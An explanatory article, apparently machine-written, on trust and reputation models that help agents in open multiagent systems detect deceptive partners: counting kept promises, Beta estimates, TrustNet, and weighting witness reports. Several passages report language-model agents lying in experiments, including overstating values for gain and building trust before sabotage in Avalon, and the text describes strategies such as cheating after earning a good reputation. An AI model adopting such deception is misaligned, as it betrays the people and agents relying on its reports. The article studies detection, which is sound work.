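# Detecting deceptive agents by trust and reputation, and why the first deceptions are missed

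## The problem of choosing honest partners among unknown agents

A multiagent system is a set of computer programs that trade, delegate work and exchange information with one another. Each program, called an agent, acts on its own behalf or its owner's without a person directing every action. Some agents deceive others. Trust and reputation models estimate how honest an agent is, mostly from its past behavior, so that other agents can deal with the honest ones and avoid the rest. Researchers have built such models since the 1990s for electronic marketplaces, peer-to-peer networks and web services. More recently, they have begun to study agents built on large language models, which also lie to one another in experiments.

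The problem is hardest in an open system, which agents of unknown design can enter and leave. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in their survey *Trust in multi-agent systems*, give two reasons. The agents serve different stakeholders, so each designer will most likely build an agent that maximises its own gain. An agent can also sell poor goods, leave as soon as it is paid, and return under a new identity with nothing held against it. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, describe the main feature of an open system as agents not knowing each other's intentions.

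### A buyer, its sellers and the benevolence assumption

For example, a buyer agent might need a batch of some material every week and find twenty sellers offering it. A seller announces the quality of its batch on a scale from 1 to 100, the buyer pays, the seller delivers, and the buyer measures the quality of what arrived. Each such purchase is a round. The buyer is the evaluating agent, because it must decide whom to rely on, and the seller whose honesty it is estimating is its partner. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (2011) describes a similar simulated market, with 100 sellers, 15 buyers and goods of quality 1 to 100.

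The simplest buyer believes every announcement and picks the highest. This is reasonable if one team wrote all twenty-one programs for a common purpose, and many early designers assumed something similar. Researchers call the assumption that every agent tells the truth and works towards the shared goal the benevolence assumption. Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000), in *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies*, warned that it can have "hazardous consequences" in open systems and offered an algorithm for estimating trust. Johnson and Santos (2004), in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, still found that most knowledge-based systems took their contributors' good faith for granted. Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, judged the assumption "rarely valid in the real world". In the market above, it fails quickly because a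 buyer that always takes the highest announcement will send its orders to whichever seller exaggerates most.

### Deception, honest error and incompetence

An agent deceives when it deliberately causes a false belief, for example by announcing one action and taking another. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) defines a deceiver as an agent that intends to make a target believe something the deceiver itself believes to be false, in order to achieve some further goal. This definition depends on what the seller believed and wanted, which the buyer cannot observe.

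Suppose that three sellers each announce 80 and deliver 50. The first knew its batch was a 50 but wanted the price of an 80, which is deception. The second trusted a faulty gauge, which is an honest error. The third meant to produce an 80 but lacks the equipment, which is incompetence. The buyer's record shows the same entry for all three, so the share of rounds that ended badly gives the buyer only a seller's failure rate, which counts lies and mistakes together.

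The difference between an incompetent seller and a deceptive one matters even to a buyer that only wants good material. An incompetent seller will probably fail about as often next month as it did last month, whatever the buyer thinks of it, so its past is a fair guide. A deceptive seller's past is less reliable because it can choose when to fail. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points to models that keep beliefs about a partner's competence separate from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate.

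An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates that choice. One language-model agent received the true values of a set of cells and sent reports on them to a second agent, which had to pick cells using only those reports. The first agent overstated the value of some cells, the second picked them, and the first then took the high-value cells in the next round. Misreporting was pervasive, and the paper interprets it as a calibrated trade-off between the agent's own gain and the joint result. Ignorance of the true values cannot explain the false reports, because the first agent had been given them.

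Experimenters can sometimes find out what an agent planned. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each language-model agent first stated privately what it intended to do, then made an announcement to the others, then acted. Comparing the stages separates an agent that planned a lie and carried it out from one that planned a lie but then did what it had announced. A buyer in a market sees only the announcement and the delivery, so it would score the second agent as honest, and it could not tell a planned lie from a sincere promise that the seller later broke. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023) gives functional definitions of belief and intention, which can be applied to a program without deciding whether it has a mind.

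Research has paid more attention to trust than to deception. Sarkadi counted 10,493 AI publications from 2000 to 2022 with "trust" in the title or abstract, and 1,480 with "deception". Word counts are a crude measure, but the gap fits Castelfranchi and Tan's observation in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies* (2002) that there were several theories of trust but fewer of deception, although agents that deal with people need both. A model that covers only trust does not distinguish a seller that lies on purpose from a machine that sometimes breaks down.

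### What authentication and market rules leave open

Digital signatures and certificates can assure the buyer that a message came from a particular seller and that nobody altered it on the way. As Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note, such security measures do not verify the quality of the information in the message, so the buyer still cannot be sure that the batch is an 80. A central authority can go further by watching transactions and punishing sellers that break the rules. However, it needs a hub through which everyone trades, and it can check whether a seller delivered far more easily than whether the delivery was good, because quality depends partly on what the buyer wanted.

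The rest is left to the agents, which can refuse to deal with sellers that have treated them badly. *The Reputation Lag Attack* (Sirur, 2022) likewise holds that trust is involved wherever an agent interacts without a guarantee that the other party will behave well.

The rules of trade can also give agents a reason to be honest. Mechanism design is the study of such rules. Under its stated assumptions, a "strategy-proof" mechanism makes truthful reporting an agent's best choice, which reduces the need to catch lies afterwards. Ramchurn and colleagues treat these rules as a complement to trust models rather than a replacement, because protocols cannot always secure honesty without losing some efficiency. The buyer in the example has no such protection, so its sellers can announce what they like.

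### From observation to decision

The buyer has two main sources of evidence about a seller. Its own rounds with the seller give it a trust value, which is its estimate of the probability that the seller will be honest in the next round. Reports from other buyers give it the seller's reputation. An agent that reports its observations of a third agent is called a witness. Some authors call any model that uses witness information a reputation model and every other model a trust model, but Pinyol and Sabater-Mir find this division very questionable. It still helps to keep the two estimates separate, because the buyer may have had too few rounds with the seller to judge it well, while a witness may lie.

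The work then runs in this order:

1. The buyer observes a round and records whether the delivery matched the announcement.
2. It scores the seller, turning the record into a trust value.
3. It asks witnesses what they have seen, and decides how far to believe them.
4. It decides whether to buy again or to classify the seller as deceptive and shun it.
5. It updates the record after the next round, and the cycle starts over.

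Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report a similar cycle from an earlier survey, in which a model records a transaction, rates it, stores the rating, recalls it when needed and adapts the agent's behaviour. They add that some models produce a degree of trust without specifying how an agent should use it. Whether a buyer should order from a seller with a trust value of 0.7 also depends on the price, the alternatives and the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause. One such mistake is false exclusion, in which the buyer avoids an honest seller that it has taken for a deceiver.

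### The complaint about learning from history

Critics object that models which learn from history detect deception only after several rounds, when the buyer has already paid for several bad batches. The detection delay is the number of rounds between an agent's first deception and its classification as deceptive, and critics consider it too long.

Johnson and Santos come closest to making the complaint that history-based trust models are slow. They observed that most of the literature on deception in agent systems bases trust on a history of interaction, and they proposed detecting deception from the correlations between agents instead. Santos and Li took the same approach six years later, using those correlations to predict how an agent would reason. Neither paper's abstract gives the number of rounds a history-based model needs.

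Researchers who favour learning from history largely concede that it takes time. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, a trust model must first gather some knowledge of the partner, and an agent that learns from its own dealings should "eventually" be able to pick out reliable partners. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* describes agents that learn "more or less gradually" which informers to believe. Schillo and colleagues let agents draw on one another's observations so that the agents could adapt quickly to a new or changing environment, which suggests that these researchers had seen the difficulty too. The disagreement is therefore about how long the delay lasts, how much harm it does, and whether any other method does better.

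A record of past behaviour can deter deception as well as detect it, since a seller that expects further orders has a reason to deliver what it announced. Manner alone is a poor guide to honesty, even among people. Sarkadi, reviewing the psychology, reports that methods which rely on verbal and non-verbal cues detect deception only slightly better than chance.

Slow detection matters most when agents interact only a few times. The relay experiment with the misreported cells lasted four rounds, so a model that needed six rounds to classify an agent could not have done so. The agents in *When Agents Lie* played ten rounds and scored their trust in each other from 1 to 5 after each one. This provides more data to learn from, but a delay of five rounds would still take up half the game.

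### Newcomers, established sellers and rare lies

Early deception is deception that an agent commits before its record can reveal it, and it takes two forms that call for different remedies.

A newcomer has no record, so if a seller that joined this morning announces 80 and ships 50, the buyer could not have predicted this from past behavior, however well its model works. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, a familiar strategy in game theory that cooperates in the first encounter and then copies the other player's last move. It loses the first encounter against a selfish opponent. In an open system the loss can recur, because an agent with a bad record can leave and return as a newcomer.

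An established seller poses a different problem, because its long, good record can mislead the buyer. Suppose a seller is honest for 30 rounds and then lies in every round. If the buyer's trust value is the share of honest rounds, the first lie lowers it from 1 to about 0.97. The value stays above 0.8 through seven lies in a row and drops below 0.8 only on the eighth, because most of the buyer's evidence still comes from the honest rounds.

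Agents do use this strategy. Sirur found in a formal model that an attacker does best by behaving well, waiting for its good reputation to spread, and then cheating until the other agents reject it, provided that those agents give old behaviour the same weight as new. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) reports something similar from language-model agents playing Avalon, a game in which some players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. In 75% of games at high reasoning effort, and 36% at low effort, saboteurs built trust by letting early missions succeed. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer agent that started with more trust was less likely to detect a lie. The paper cautions that this result describes its simulated customer and may not apply to people.

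"Rare deception" is also ambiguous. It can mean that few agents deceive or that each deceiver rarely lies. If 10 sellers in a market of 1,000 lie at every sale, about 1% of sales are deceptive. The same is true if all 1,000 lie at one sale in a hundred, but the buyer then faces quite different difficulties.

When deceivers are few but always lie, a single purchase from one produces a bad result, but buyers can't easily tell it from honest error. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 sellers are deceivers, and honest sellers miss their announced quality in 5% of rounds. If buyers try each seller once, they will see 10 bad deliveries from the deceivers and about 50 from honest sellers. If a buyer shuns every seller after one bad delivery, about five in six of the sellers it shuns will be honest.

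If each seller lies in one sale out of a hundred, the lies are hard to detect. A buyer that purchases 50 times from one seller has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of encountering no lies. Any lies it does encounter are hard to tell from honest mistakes, because with the same 5% rate of mistakes, occasional lying raises the seller's failure rate only to about 6%. The seller can also choose when to lie, and if it lies on the largest order of the year, the number of bad rounds will understate the buyer's loss.

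## Scoring a partner from observed rounds

The simplest way to turn a record into a trust value is to divide the number of rounds in which the partner kept its word by the number of rounds observed. Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos built their trust algorithm on this fraction. They set out the procedure in *Who can you trust* (1999), a year before *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies* appeared. In the 1999 paper, agents announced their moves in a game before playing them, so that an observer could compare the announcement with the move.

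Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Formalising trust as a computational concept*, had already represented trust as a number from −1 to +1. An agent cooperated when its trust exceeded a threshold that depended on the risk and importance of the situation. The fraction of kept promises is a narrower measure, but it is a probability, so an agent can check it against what the partner does next.

### A prisoner's dilemma with announcements

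The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Schillo (2000), in *Vertrauen und Betrug in Multi-Agenten Systemen*, a thesis on trust and deception, uses the usual payoffs, with the evaluating agent's points first in each cell and its partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
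| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent more whatever its partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But if both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 1 point when it could have had 3. In the standard game the players cannot communicate, so they have no opportunity to lie. Schillo and colleagues gave them one by adding announcements and a choice of partner. Each round has five steps:

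1. Every agent that wants to play pays a stake. In the thesis this is one point out of a starting stock of 20, and an agent with no points left drops out.
2. The agents find partners. They take turns in random order. The agent whose turn it is announces a game and the move it intends to make, and the others reply whether they want to play and what they would do. It may ask other agents about the candidates before it picks one, and the candidate it picks may make the same enquiries about it.
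3. The two partners play. Neither has to make the move it announced.
4. Each agent learns the results of the games in its neighbourhood, which is a limited part of the population.
5. The agents collect their payoffs.

The stake has an effect similar to punishment by an authority, which this game lacks. An agent pays one point to enter each round and loses it if it finds no partner, so an agent that everyone shuns would be bankrupt after 20 rounds. A cooperative agent that keeps believing liars would go bankrupt just as fast, because it wins nothing. Two agents that defect against each other only get their stakes back.

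An earlier game by Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell had also mixed egoists with altruists, and constant defection did not benefit the egoists or their group in the long run. However, its players knew which type they were facing. Schillo and colleagues removed that knowledge, so their agents had to infer the others' behaviour from the results. They also gave each agent a probability of acting in character, so an egoist could sometimes cooperate.

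### From yes-or-no judgements to a trust value

After each game it observes, the evaluating agent asks whether the partner made the move it had announced. The answer is yes or no. If the partner kept its word in e of the n games observed, the trust value is:

T = e/n

Schillo and colleagues call this the natural approximation of the probability that the partner will be honest in the next game. The agent gives its neighbours' games the same weight as its own, so it can score an agent it has never played.

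The table below shows ten rounds with one invented partner. The last column is the Beta estimate, which adjusts the fraction to work better on short records.

| Round | Announced | Played | Kept its word? | T = e/n | (e+1)/(n+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | – | – | – | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
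| 3 | Defect | Defect | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | No | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 7 | Defect | Defect | Yes | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Defect | Defect | Yes | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Cooperate | Defect | No | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 10 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The partner kept its word in eight rounds out of ten, so T is 0.8. It cooperated in only five.

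### Why honesty and cooperation need separate scores

In rounds 3, 7 and 8 the partner honestly announced that it would defect, which gave its opponent fair warning. A single score for "good behaviour" would group these rounds with rounds 5 and 9, in which the partner promised to cooperate and did not. The same distinction applies in the weekly market for material. A seller that announces a quality of 50 and delivers a 50 has told the truth, and a buyer that needs an 80 can order elsewhere.

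Schillo therefore keeps two fractions for each agent. Honesty (E) is the share of rounds in which the agent did what it announced. Altruism (A) is the share in which it cooperated, even though the other player might defect. An agent that has just received an offer to cooperate needs both, because the offer can come about in two ways: the partner may intend to cooperate, or it may intend to defect and be lying. The thesis calculates the chance that the partner will keep its offer as:

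W = A / (A + (1 − A)(1 − E))

The formula omits the case where an agent announces defection and then cooperates, because the agent would gain nothing from that lie. The simple fraction e/n would still count that round as dishonest, just as it would lower a seller's score for delivering better goods than promised.

Schillo compares three potential partners, here called Q, R and S. Q has an altruism of 2/3 and an honesty of 3/4, which makes W about 0.89. R is slightly more honest, at 0.8, but its altruism is only 1/3, so its W is about 0.71. S is the most altruistic, at 3/4, but its honesty is 1/4 and its W is 0.8. Q has the highest W and is the best choice, but an agent that looked only at honesty would choose R, and one that looked only at altruism would choose S.

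The formula is flawed because (1 − E) should be the chance that the partner lies when it intends to defect, but the thesis defines E over all rounds. Every sincere offer to cooperate therefore raises E, even though it shows nothing about what the partner announces when it means to defect. For the partner in the table, A is 0.5 and E is 0.8, which gives a W of 0.83. Yet the partner cooperated in only five of the seven rounds in which it offered to, or 0.71. Measuring honesty only in the five rounds where it defected gives an E of 0.6, and the formula then also gives 0.71. A buyer deciding whether to believe a particular kind of promise can avoid the problem by counting how often the seller has kept promises of that kind.

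Castelfranchi and Falcone's model multiplies five values to obtain a degree of trust, but it did not specify how to calculate one of them, the partner's intention. Schillo used W for that value and set the other four to 1. The thesis also distinguishes trustworthiness, the estimate, from trust, the attitude an agent takes in a particular interaction. An agent might reasonably accept a partner with low estimated trustworthiness if little depends on the outcome.

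### The 1999 experiments

Schillo and colleagues ran the game as a Java simulation. They gave agents one of three levels of honesty and one of three levels of altruism. Each of the nine combinations had six agents, for a population of 54. In each group of six, three agents could use TrustNet, the researchers' method of combining reports from witnesses that may conceal what they saw. The other three relied on their own observations and were the control group. The published chart covers about 40 rounds.

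The egoists earned most in the first few rounds because they consistently intended to betray their partners and the altruists did not yet have enough experience to avoid them. The nine altruists with TrustNet needed "approximately sixteen games" to learn whom they could safely play with. The altruists in the control group, which tests the simple fraction, took about eight rounds longer to overtake the egoists.

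These figures support the complaint that trust models learn slowly, but they do not measure the detection delay. They show when a group of agents began to do well in a population of mixed types, and each judgement could have rested on far fewer or far more observations. If each agent played one game a round, it had met at most 16 of its 53 potential partners after 16 rounds, so much of what it knew must have come from watching its neighbours or asking witnesses.

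The evidence is also thin. Schillo and colleagues called the results preliminary and showed three groups from one set of data, though they said other experiments supported their reading. When they let agents observe a larger share of the population, the control groups tended to do better relative to the TrustNet groups. They attributed this to agents gaining less from asking others when they see more for themselves. Schillo's thesis reports that trust combined with communication brought a benefit of more than 15% in the societies studied, and that the benefit was greatest where agents could observe little themselves.

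Each agent in these experiments also had a fixed probability of being honest. An agent with an honesty of 0.33 did not become more truthful when others were watching or save its lies for valuable games. The experiments therefore show that counting works when each partner has a stable tendency to lie. The researchers left strategic lying and changes in behaviour for later work.

### Short records and the Beta estimate

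The fraction e/n performs worst at the start of a relationship. When n is 0, it is undefined, so the agent needs another rule for dealing with a stranger. After one round, the fraction is either 1 or 0, so the agent regards its partner as either perfectly honest or certain to lie.

This can lead to poor choices. Suppose one seller has kept its word in its only sale and another has kept it in 48 sales out of 50. T is 1 for the first and 0.96 for the second, so a buyer that picks the highest value will prefer the seller it hardly knows. Similarly, a seller whose only delivery was bad has a T of 0. If the buyer then refuses to deal with that seller and cannot see its other sales, it will never collect the evidence that would correct the score.

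A common remedy is to add one imaginary honest round and one imaginary dishonest round to the record:

(e + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the Beta estimate, which *A computational model of trust and reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) and *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) use in various forms. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.67 after one honest round or 0.33 after one dishonest round, and never reaches 0 or 1. It reverses the order of the two sellers, giving 0.67 to the newcomer and 0.94 to the established one.

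The imaginary rounds follow from a standard piece of probability theory. Let p be the partner's unknown probability of keeping its word, and assume that before the first round every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A record with e honest rounds and n − e dishonest ones has a probability proportional to:

p^e × (1 − p)^(n − e)

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, then gives each value of p a plausibility proportional to this expression. The resulting curve is a Beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and n − e + 1. Its average is (e + 1)/(n + 2).

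The curve also shows how much evidence supports the estimate. T is 0.8 both for a partner that kept its word in 8 of 10 rounds and for one that kept it in 80 of 100. The Beta estimates are also close, at 0.75 and 0.79. But the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its width, is about 0.12 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. An agent that stores only the estimate cannot distinguish a stranger from a partner that lied in 50 of 100 rounds, because both score 0.5.

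The starting value of 0.5 is an assumption. A designer who expects most newcomers to be honest could begin with nine imaginary honest rounds and one dishonest round, so that a newcomer scores 0.9 at first and still scores 0.82 after its first lie. In a market full of deceivers, trusting newcomers this much would lead to large losses. The more imaginary rounds the designer adds, the more real rounds it takes to outweigh them.

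Even the ordinary Beta estimate is cautious enough to delay the detection of a liar. Suppose a buyer shuns any seller scoring below 0.3, and honest sellers miss their announced quality in 5% of rounds. With e/n, the buyer would shun 5% of honest newcomers after their first delivery. With the Beta estimate, it would wait for a second bad delivery, because the score is 0.33 after one and 0.25 after two. Only 0.25% of honest newcomers fail in both of their first two rounds, but a newcomer that always lies would also get a second order.

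The choice between the formulas matters less as the record grows. After n rounds, their scores differ by at most 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.08 for ten rounds and less than 0.01 for a hundred. The Beta estimate makes an agent more careful when the record is short, but it adds no information about the partner.

### What both formulas assume

Both formulas treat the partner as having a fixed probability of honesty and deciding each round independently, so the order of the rounds does not affect the score. If the two lies in the ten-round record had come in rounds 9 and 10, T would still be 0.8, even though the partner might have started lying permanently.

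The probability also has to be the same whoever the partner is dealing with. Suppose the agent has watched a partner keep its word to nine neighbours, and the partner then lies to the agent in their first game together. T is 0.9, which is a fair estimate if the lie happened by chance but badly wrong if the partner treats its neighbours well and cheats outsiders. The rounds may also not be independent. For example, a seller that misdescribes its goods in a contract for ten deliveries adds ten dishonest entries to the record with one decision.

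The formulas also need outcomes that the agent can check. This is easy in the game, where there are only two moves and the results become public. In the market, a batch announced as an 80 might measure 78, and the buyer has to decide whether that counts as a kept promise. If it allows a margin of five points, a seller that always announces 80 and delivers 75 will have a perfect record, but with no margin, ordinary variation in the goods will look like dishonesty. A yes-or-no judgment also ignores the size of a shortfall, so missing by 6 points counts the same as missing by 60.

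Mistakes in checking make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose a buyer wrongly marks 5% of honest deliveries as dishonest and fails to notice 20% of dishonest ones. A seller that is always honest will average a T of 0.95. One that is honest 60% of the time will average 0.65, because the buyer correctly marks 57% of all its deliveries as honest and wrongly marks another 8% as honest. The buyer therefore sees a gap of 0.3 between the two sellers, when the true gap is 0.4.

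A buyer cannot check some of a seller's claims. Suppose a seller makes ten statements about quality, which the buyer can measure, and ten about rival buyers' offers, which it cannot verify. If the seller tells the truth about quality and lies about the offers, T will be 1 on the statements the buyer can check, although only half of the 20 were honest. In most markets the buyer also cannot see what a seller promised and delivered to others. Its record therefore grows only when it buys, whereas the agents in the simulation also learned from their neighbours' games.

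Finally, every round has equal weight. The next round can change T by at most 1/(n + 1), which is why the seller with 30 honest rounds could lie seven times in a row and still score above 0.8. Giving old rounds less weight makes the score respond faster, but it discards evidence about partners that have not changed.

Weighting rounds equally also ignores how much each one was worth. If a seller delivers nine orders worth 1 each as promised and then cheats on one worth 91, T is 0.9, but the honest orders make up only 9% of the total value. The buyer could weight each order by its value instead. The score would then better reflect the buyer's losses, but here it would depend almost entirely on a single order.

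## Using witnesses who may withhold or falsify reports

A buyer that orders from a seller once a week needs almost a year to collect fifty observations. If ten other buyers have each dealt with that seller five times, the buyer can collect fifty in one day by asking them. For a seller that keeps its word in 80% of rounds, the standard error of T = e/n (roughly, the typical distance of T from the true probability) is about 0.18 after five rounds and 0.06 after fifty.

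*Crowd Vetting* (2020) analyzes this gain mathematically for teams of robots that must tell legitimate members from malicious ones. A robot can judge another by the majority of its own observations. If each observation is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the verdict will be right with probability 1 − δ after log(1/δ)/(2ε²) observations. For example, a robot whose observations are each right 70% of the time needs 38 of them to keep its risk of error to 5%, while ten such robots that pool their observations need about four each.

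These figures assume that the observations are independent and that the witnesses report them truthfully.

### When fifty reports contain fewer observations

If ten buyers all watched the same five sales, their fifty reports cover only five sales. Rumours also cause double counting. Suppose one buyer has seen five deliveries and tells a second buyer, which adds them to five it saw itself and reports ten. An agent that asks both buyers will count fifteen deliveries when there were only ten. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, avoid this by letting witnesses report only what they have observed directly.

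Separate deliveries can also be correlated. If a seller ships to all ten buyers from the same stock, one bad batch will spoil several orders at once. When every pair among n observations has a correlation of ρ, the n observations are worth about as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, fifty observations are worth about 8.5 independent ones.

A truthful report can also mislead, because a seller may treat the witness differently from the agent asking for the report. Teacy, Luck and colleagues, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (2012), list this among the sources of error that affect reputation but not direct experience.

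### TrustNet and the correction for hidden successes

TrustNet, the method that Schillo and colleagues designed for their game with announcements, addresses overlap and concealment. Each agent builds its own graph, in which the nodes are agents and an arrow from a witness to another agent records what the witness reported about that agent. Ramchurn and colleagues add that each node holds two values, for honesty and altruism, which the graph's owner uses to judge the witness.

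The owner asks for individual observations instead of summaries. Suppose three witnesses each report that a partner kept its word in four games out of five. They might have seen fifteen different games or the same five. If they list the games, the owner can recognise the duplicates and count each game once.

A witness can still leave games off its list. TrustNet assumes that witnesses never invent failures but may hide successes. This is plausible in the game, where a witness that has found a cooperative partner may want to keep it for itself. The model treats hiding as a random process in which the witness reports every failure but discloses each success only with probability p. If it reports h successes and d failures, the owner estimates that it saw h/p successes, and the trust value becomes:

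T = (h/p) / (h/p + d)

For example, if a witness reports four honest rounds and two dishonest ones, T is 4/6, or 0.67. If the witness discloses successes with probability 0.5, it probably saw about eight honest rounds, so T rises to 8/10, or 0.80. The four extra rounds are an estimate, and the owner still has only six reported observations.

The result depends heavily on p, which the owner has to learn. The owner could estimate p by comparing the witness's reports with successes that both of them saw. But with ten such successes and a true value of 0.5, there is about a 90% chance that the witness will have disclosed between three and seven of them. T would then range from 0.87, if the owner estimates p as 0.3, down to 0.74, if it estimates 0.7.

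Because p cannot exceed 1, the correction never lowers T. It protects honest partners from witnesses that conceal their good behaviour, but offers no protection against an accomplice that hides failures. Suppose a partner was honest in eight rounds and dishonest in six, and its accomplice reports all eight successes but only two of the failures. The true fraction of honest rounds is 0.57, but the reported fraction is 0.80. If the owner then corrects for hidden successes with a p of 0.5, T rises to 0.89.

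Descriptions of the model differ on how far witnesses can lie. Ramchurn and colleagues write that an agent learns over multiple interactions the probability that a witness will lie to it. In their 1999 paper *Who can you trust dealing with deception*, Schillo and colleagues also warn in general terms that witnesses may try to deceive others about what they observed. But the correction only covers witnesses that hide successes, so an agent using it has no defence against a witness that invents a betrayal.

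### How many witnesses to ask

An agent can also tolerate some false reports without knowing who made them, by asking enough witnesses that the honest ones will probably be in the majority. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, calculated how many witnesses it needs. They assumed a population of N users, of which a known number l are liars, who always call good service providers bad and bad ones good. The agent picks q users at random and asks each about every provider. It then chooses at random among the providers that a majority rated good.

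The agent uses the smallest q that satisfies this condition:

Sum over all i greater than q/2 of [C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i)] / C(N, q) ≥ g

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that exactly i of the q users are honest, so the sum is the probability of an honest majority. The agent's designer sets g, the probability required. For a population of 40, the formula gives:

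| Liars among 40 users | Witnesses needed for g = 80% | Witnesses needed for g = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 25 |

Sen and Sajja tested the method in a simulation with 40 users and 100 tasks. Good providers had an average performance of 0.8 and poor ones 0.2, and 20 users could observe each task. With a 95% guarantee, the users' results held steady until there were about 16 liars and then declined. Sen and Sajja attributed the decline to the method requiring more witnesses than there were users. Their formula does not support this explanation, because 25 witnesses are enough when there are 16 liars, and asking all 40 users would always produce an honest majority of 24 to 16. The decline may instead occur because honest users sometimes misjudge a provider, and a few such mistakes can reverse a narrow majority.

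The guarantee therefore covers only whether most of the witnesses are honest, and an honest majority may still be wrong. Performance also fell when fewer users could observe each task, and when the agent underestimated the number of liars. For example, an agent that expects four liars will ask three witnesses and count on a 98% chance that most of them are honest. If there are actually eight liars, the chance is 90%.

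A newcomer can use this method at once because it needs no history with the witnesses, but it must send more messages and have a good estimate of how many witnesses lie. Ramchurn and colleagues note that the approach Sen and others developed fails when there are too few witnesses, because perhaps none of them has met the liar in question yet.

### Learning which witnesses lie

An agent that deals with the same witnesses repeatedly can check their reports against its own experience. Yu and Singh's method for doing this is based on the weighted majority algorithm, which combines predictions from several sources. The agent gives each witness a weight and reduces it when the witness's predictions turn out to be wrong.

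In Yu and Singh's system, an agent finds witnesses by asking its neighbours about a partner. A neighbour that knows the partner gives its rating, and one that does not can refer the agent to others. Yu and Singh call the resulting network a TrustNet, as Schillo and colleagues do, but they handle the reports differently.

A witness divides its belief among three possibilities: the partner is trustworthy, it is untrustworthy, or the witness does not know. The three shares add up to 1. The agent then processes the reports in four steps:

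1. It gives each new witness a weight of 1.
2. It multiplies the witness's "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" shares by the weight and moves the remainder to "don't know".
3. It combines all the reports into a prediction, using Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence from separate sources.
4. After learning how the partner performs, it multiplies each witness's weight by 1 − (1 − β) × |predicted − observed|, where the prediction is the one implied by that witness's report, and β is a setting between 0 and 1.

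Suppose a witness puts 0.8 on "trustworthy" and 0.2 on "don't know". At full weight, this report implies a probability of 0.83 that the partner is trustworthy. At a weight of 0.2, the share on "trustworthy" falls to 0.16, the share on "don't know" rises to 0.84, and the implied probability falls to 0.54. The agent now treats the report as almost uninformative, but does not conclude the opposite of what the witness reported.

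With β at 0.5, a witness whose report implies 0.1 when the partner's true performance is 0.9 keeps 60% of its weight. If each later report missed by the same amount, its weight would be 0.36 after two checks and 0.13 after four. In practice the decline slows, because a report with a low weight moves towards 0.5 and so misses by less. The formula never raises a weight, so an honest witness that makes occasional mistakes cannot regain the weight it loses.

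Yu and Singh tested the method on 100 simulated agents, of which 30 were deceptive witnesses. Ten reversed their ratings, ten exaggerated upwards and ten exaggerated downwards. The exaggerations were mild, changing a true rating of 0.5 to 0.55 or about 0.44. Ten randomly chosen agents evaluated all the others.

The average error in their predictions fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles and below 0.05 after 8,000. By cycle 5,000, the average weight of the witnesses that reversed their ratings had fallen from 1 to about 0.2, while the weights of honest witnesses had hardly changed. Asking more witnesses helped much less than learning which ones to believe. At cycle 5,000, asking six witnesses instead of one reduced the error only from 20% to 17%. Yu and Singh suggest that this may be partly because only 10% of the agents reversed their ratings.

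Only one agent sends a query in each cycle, so 5,000 cycles amount to about 50 queries per agent, and 8,000 to about 80. Witnesses help an agent judge a partner faster, but the agent first needs time to judge the witnesses. It can recover some of that time because a witness it has checked on one seller can help it assess many others. In a new market, though, it has to judge sellers and witnesses at the same time.

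The witnesses in this experiment also behaved consistently. Yu and Singh expect the method to work on witnesses that lie only some of the time or only to some agents, but they did not test this.

Some false reports also go unchecked. If a witness praises a bad seller, the buyer orders, receives a poor batch and lowers the witness's weight. But if the witness condemns a good seller, the buyer may stay away and never discover the lie. The buyer can test such reports by occasionally placing a small order with a condemned seller, although some of these orders will go to sellers that really are bad.

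An agent can learn faster by punishing false reports more heavily than it rewards true ones. *IPEK* (2026) describes such a system for vehicles that warn each other about events on the road. For one class of critical events, two false reports reduce a vehicle's trust from 0.5 to below 0.1, and returning from 0.1 to 0.5 takes five correct reports. The heavier penalties also lower trust in honest vehicles, which sometimes make mistakes. An honest vehicle that is wrong 5% of the time settles at a trust of about 0.79 for these events, compared with 0.91 for a class with milder penalties.

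### Discounting reports or reversing them

The Beta Reputation System applies the Beta estimate to pooled reports, and originally had no defence against false ones. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a seller with 100 genuine reports from buyers. If the seller can submit a million fictitious successes under a false identity, its score will be about 0.9999 or higher, however badly it treated those buyers.

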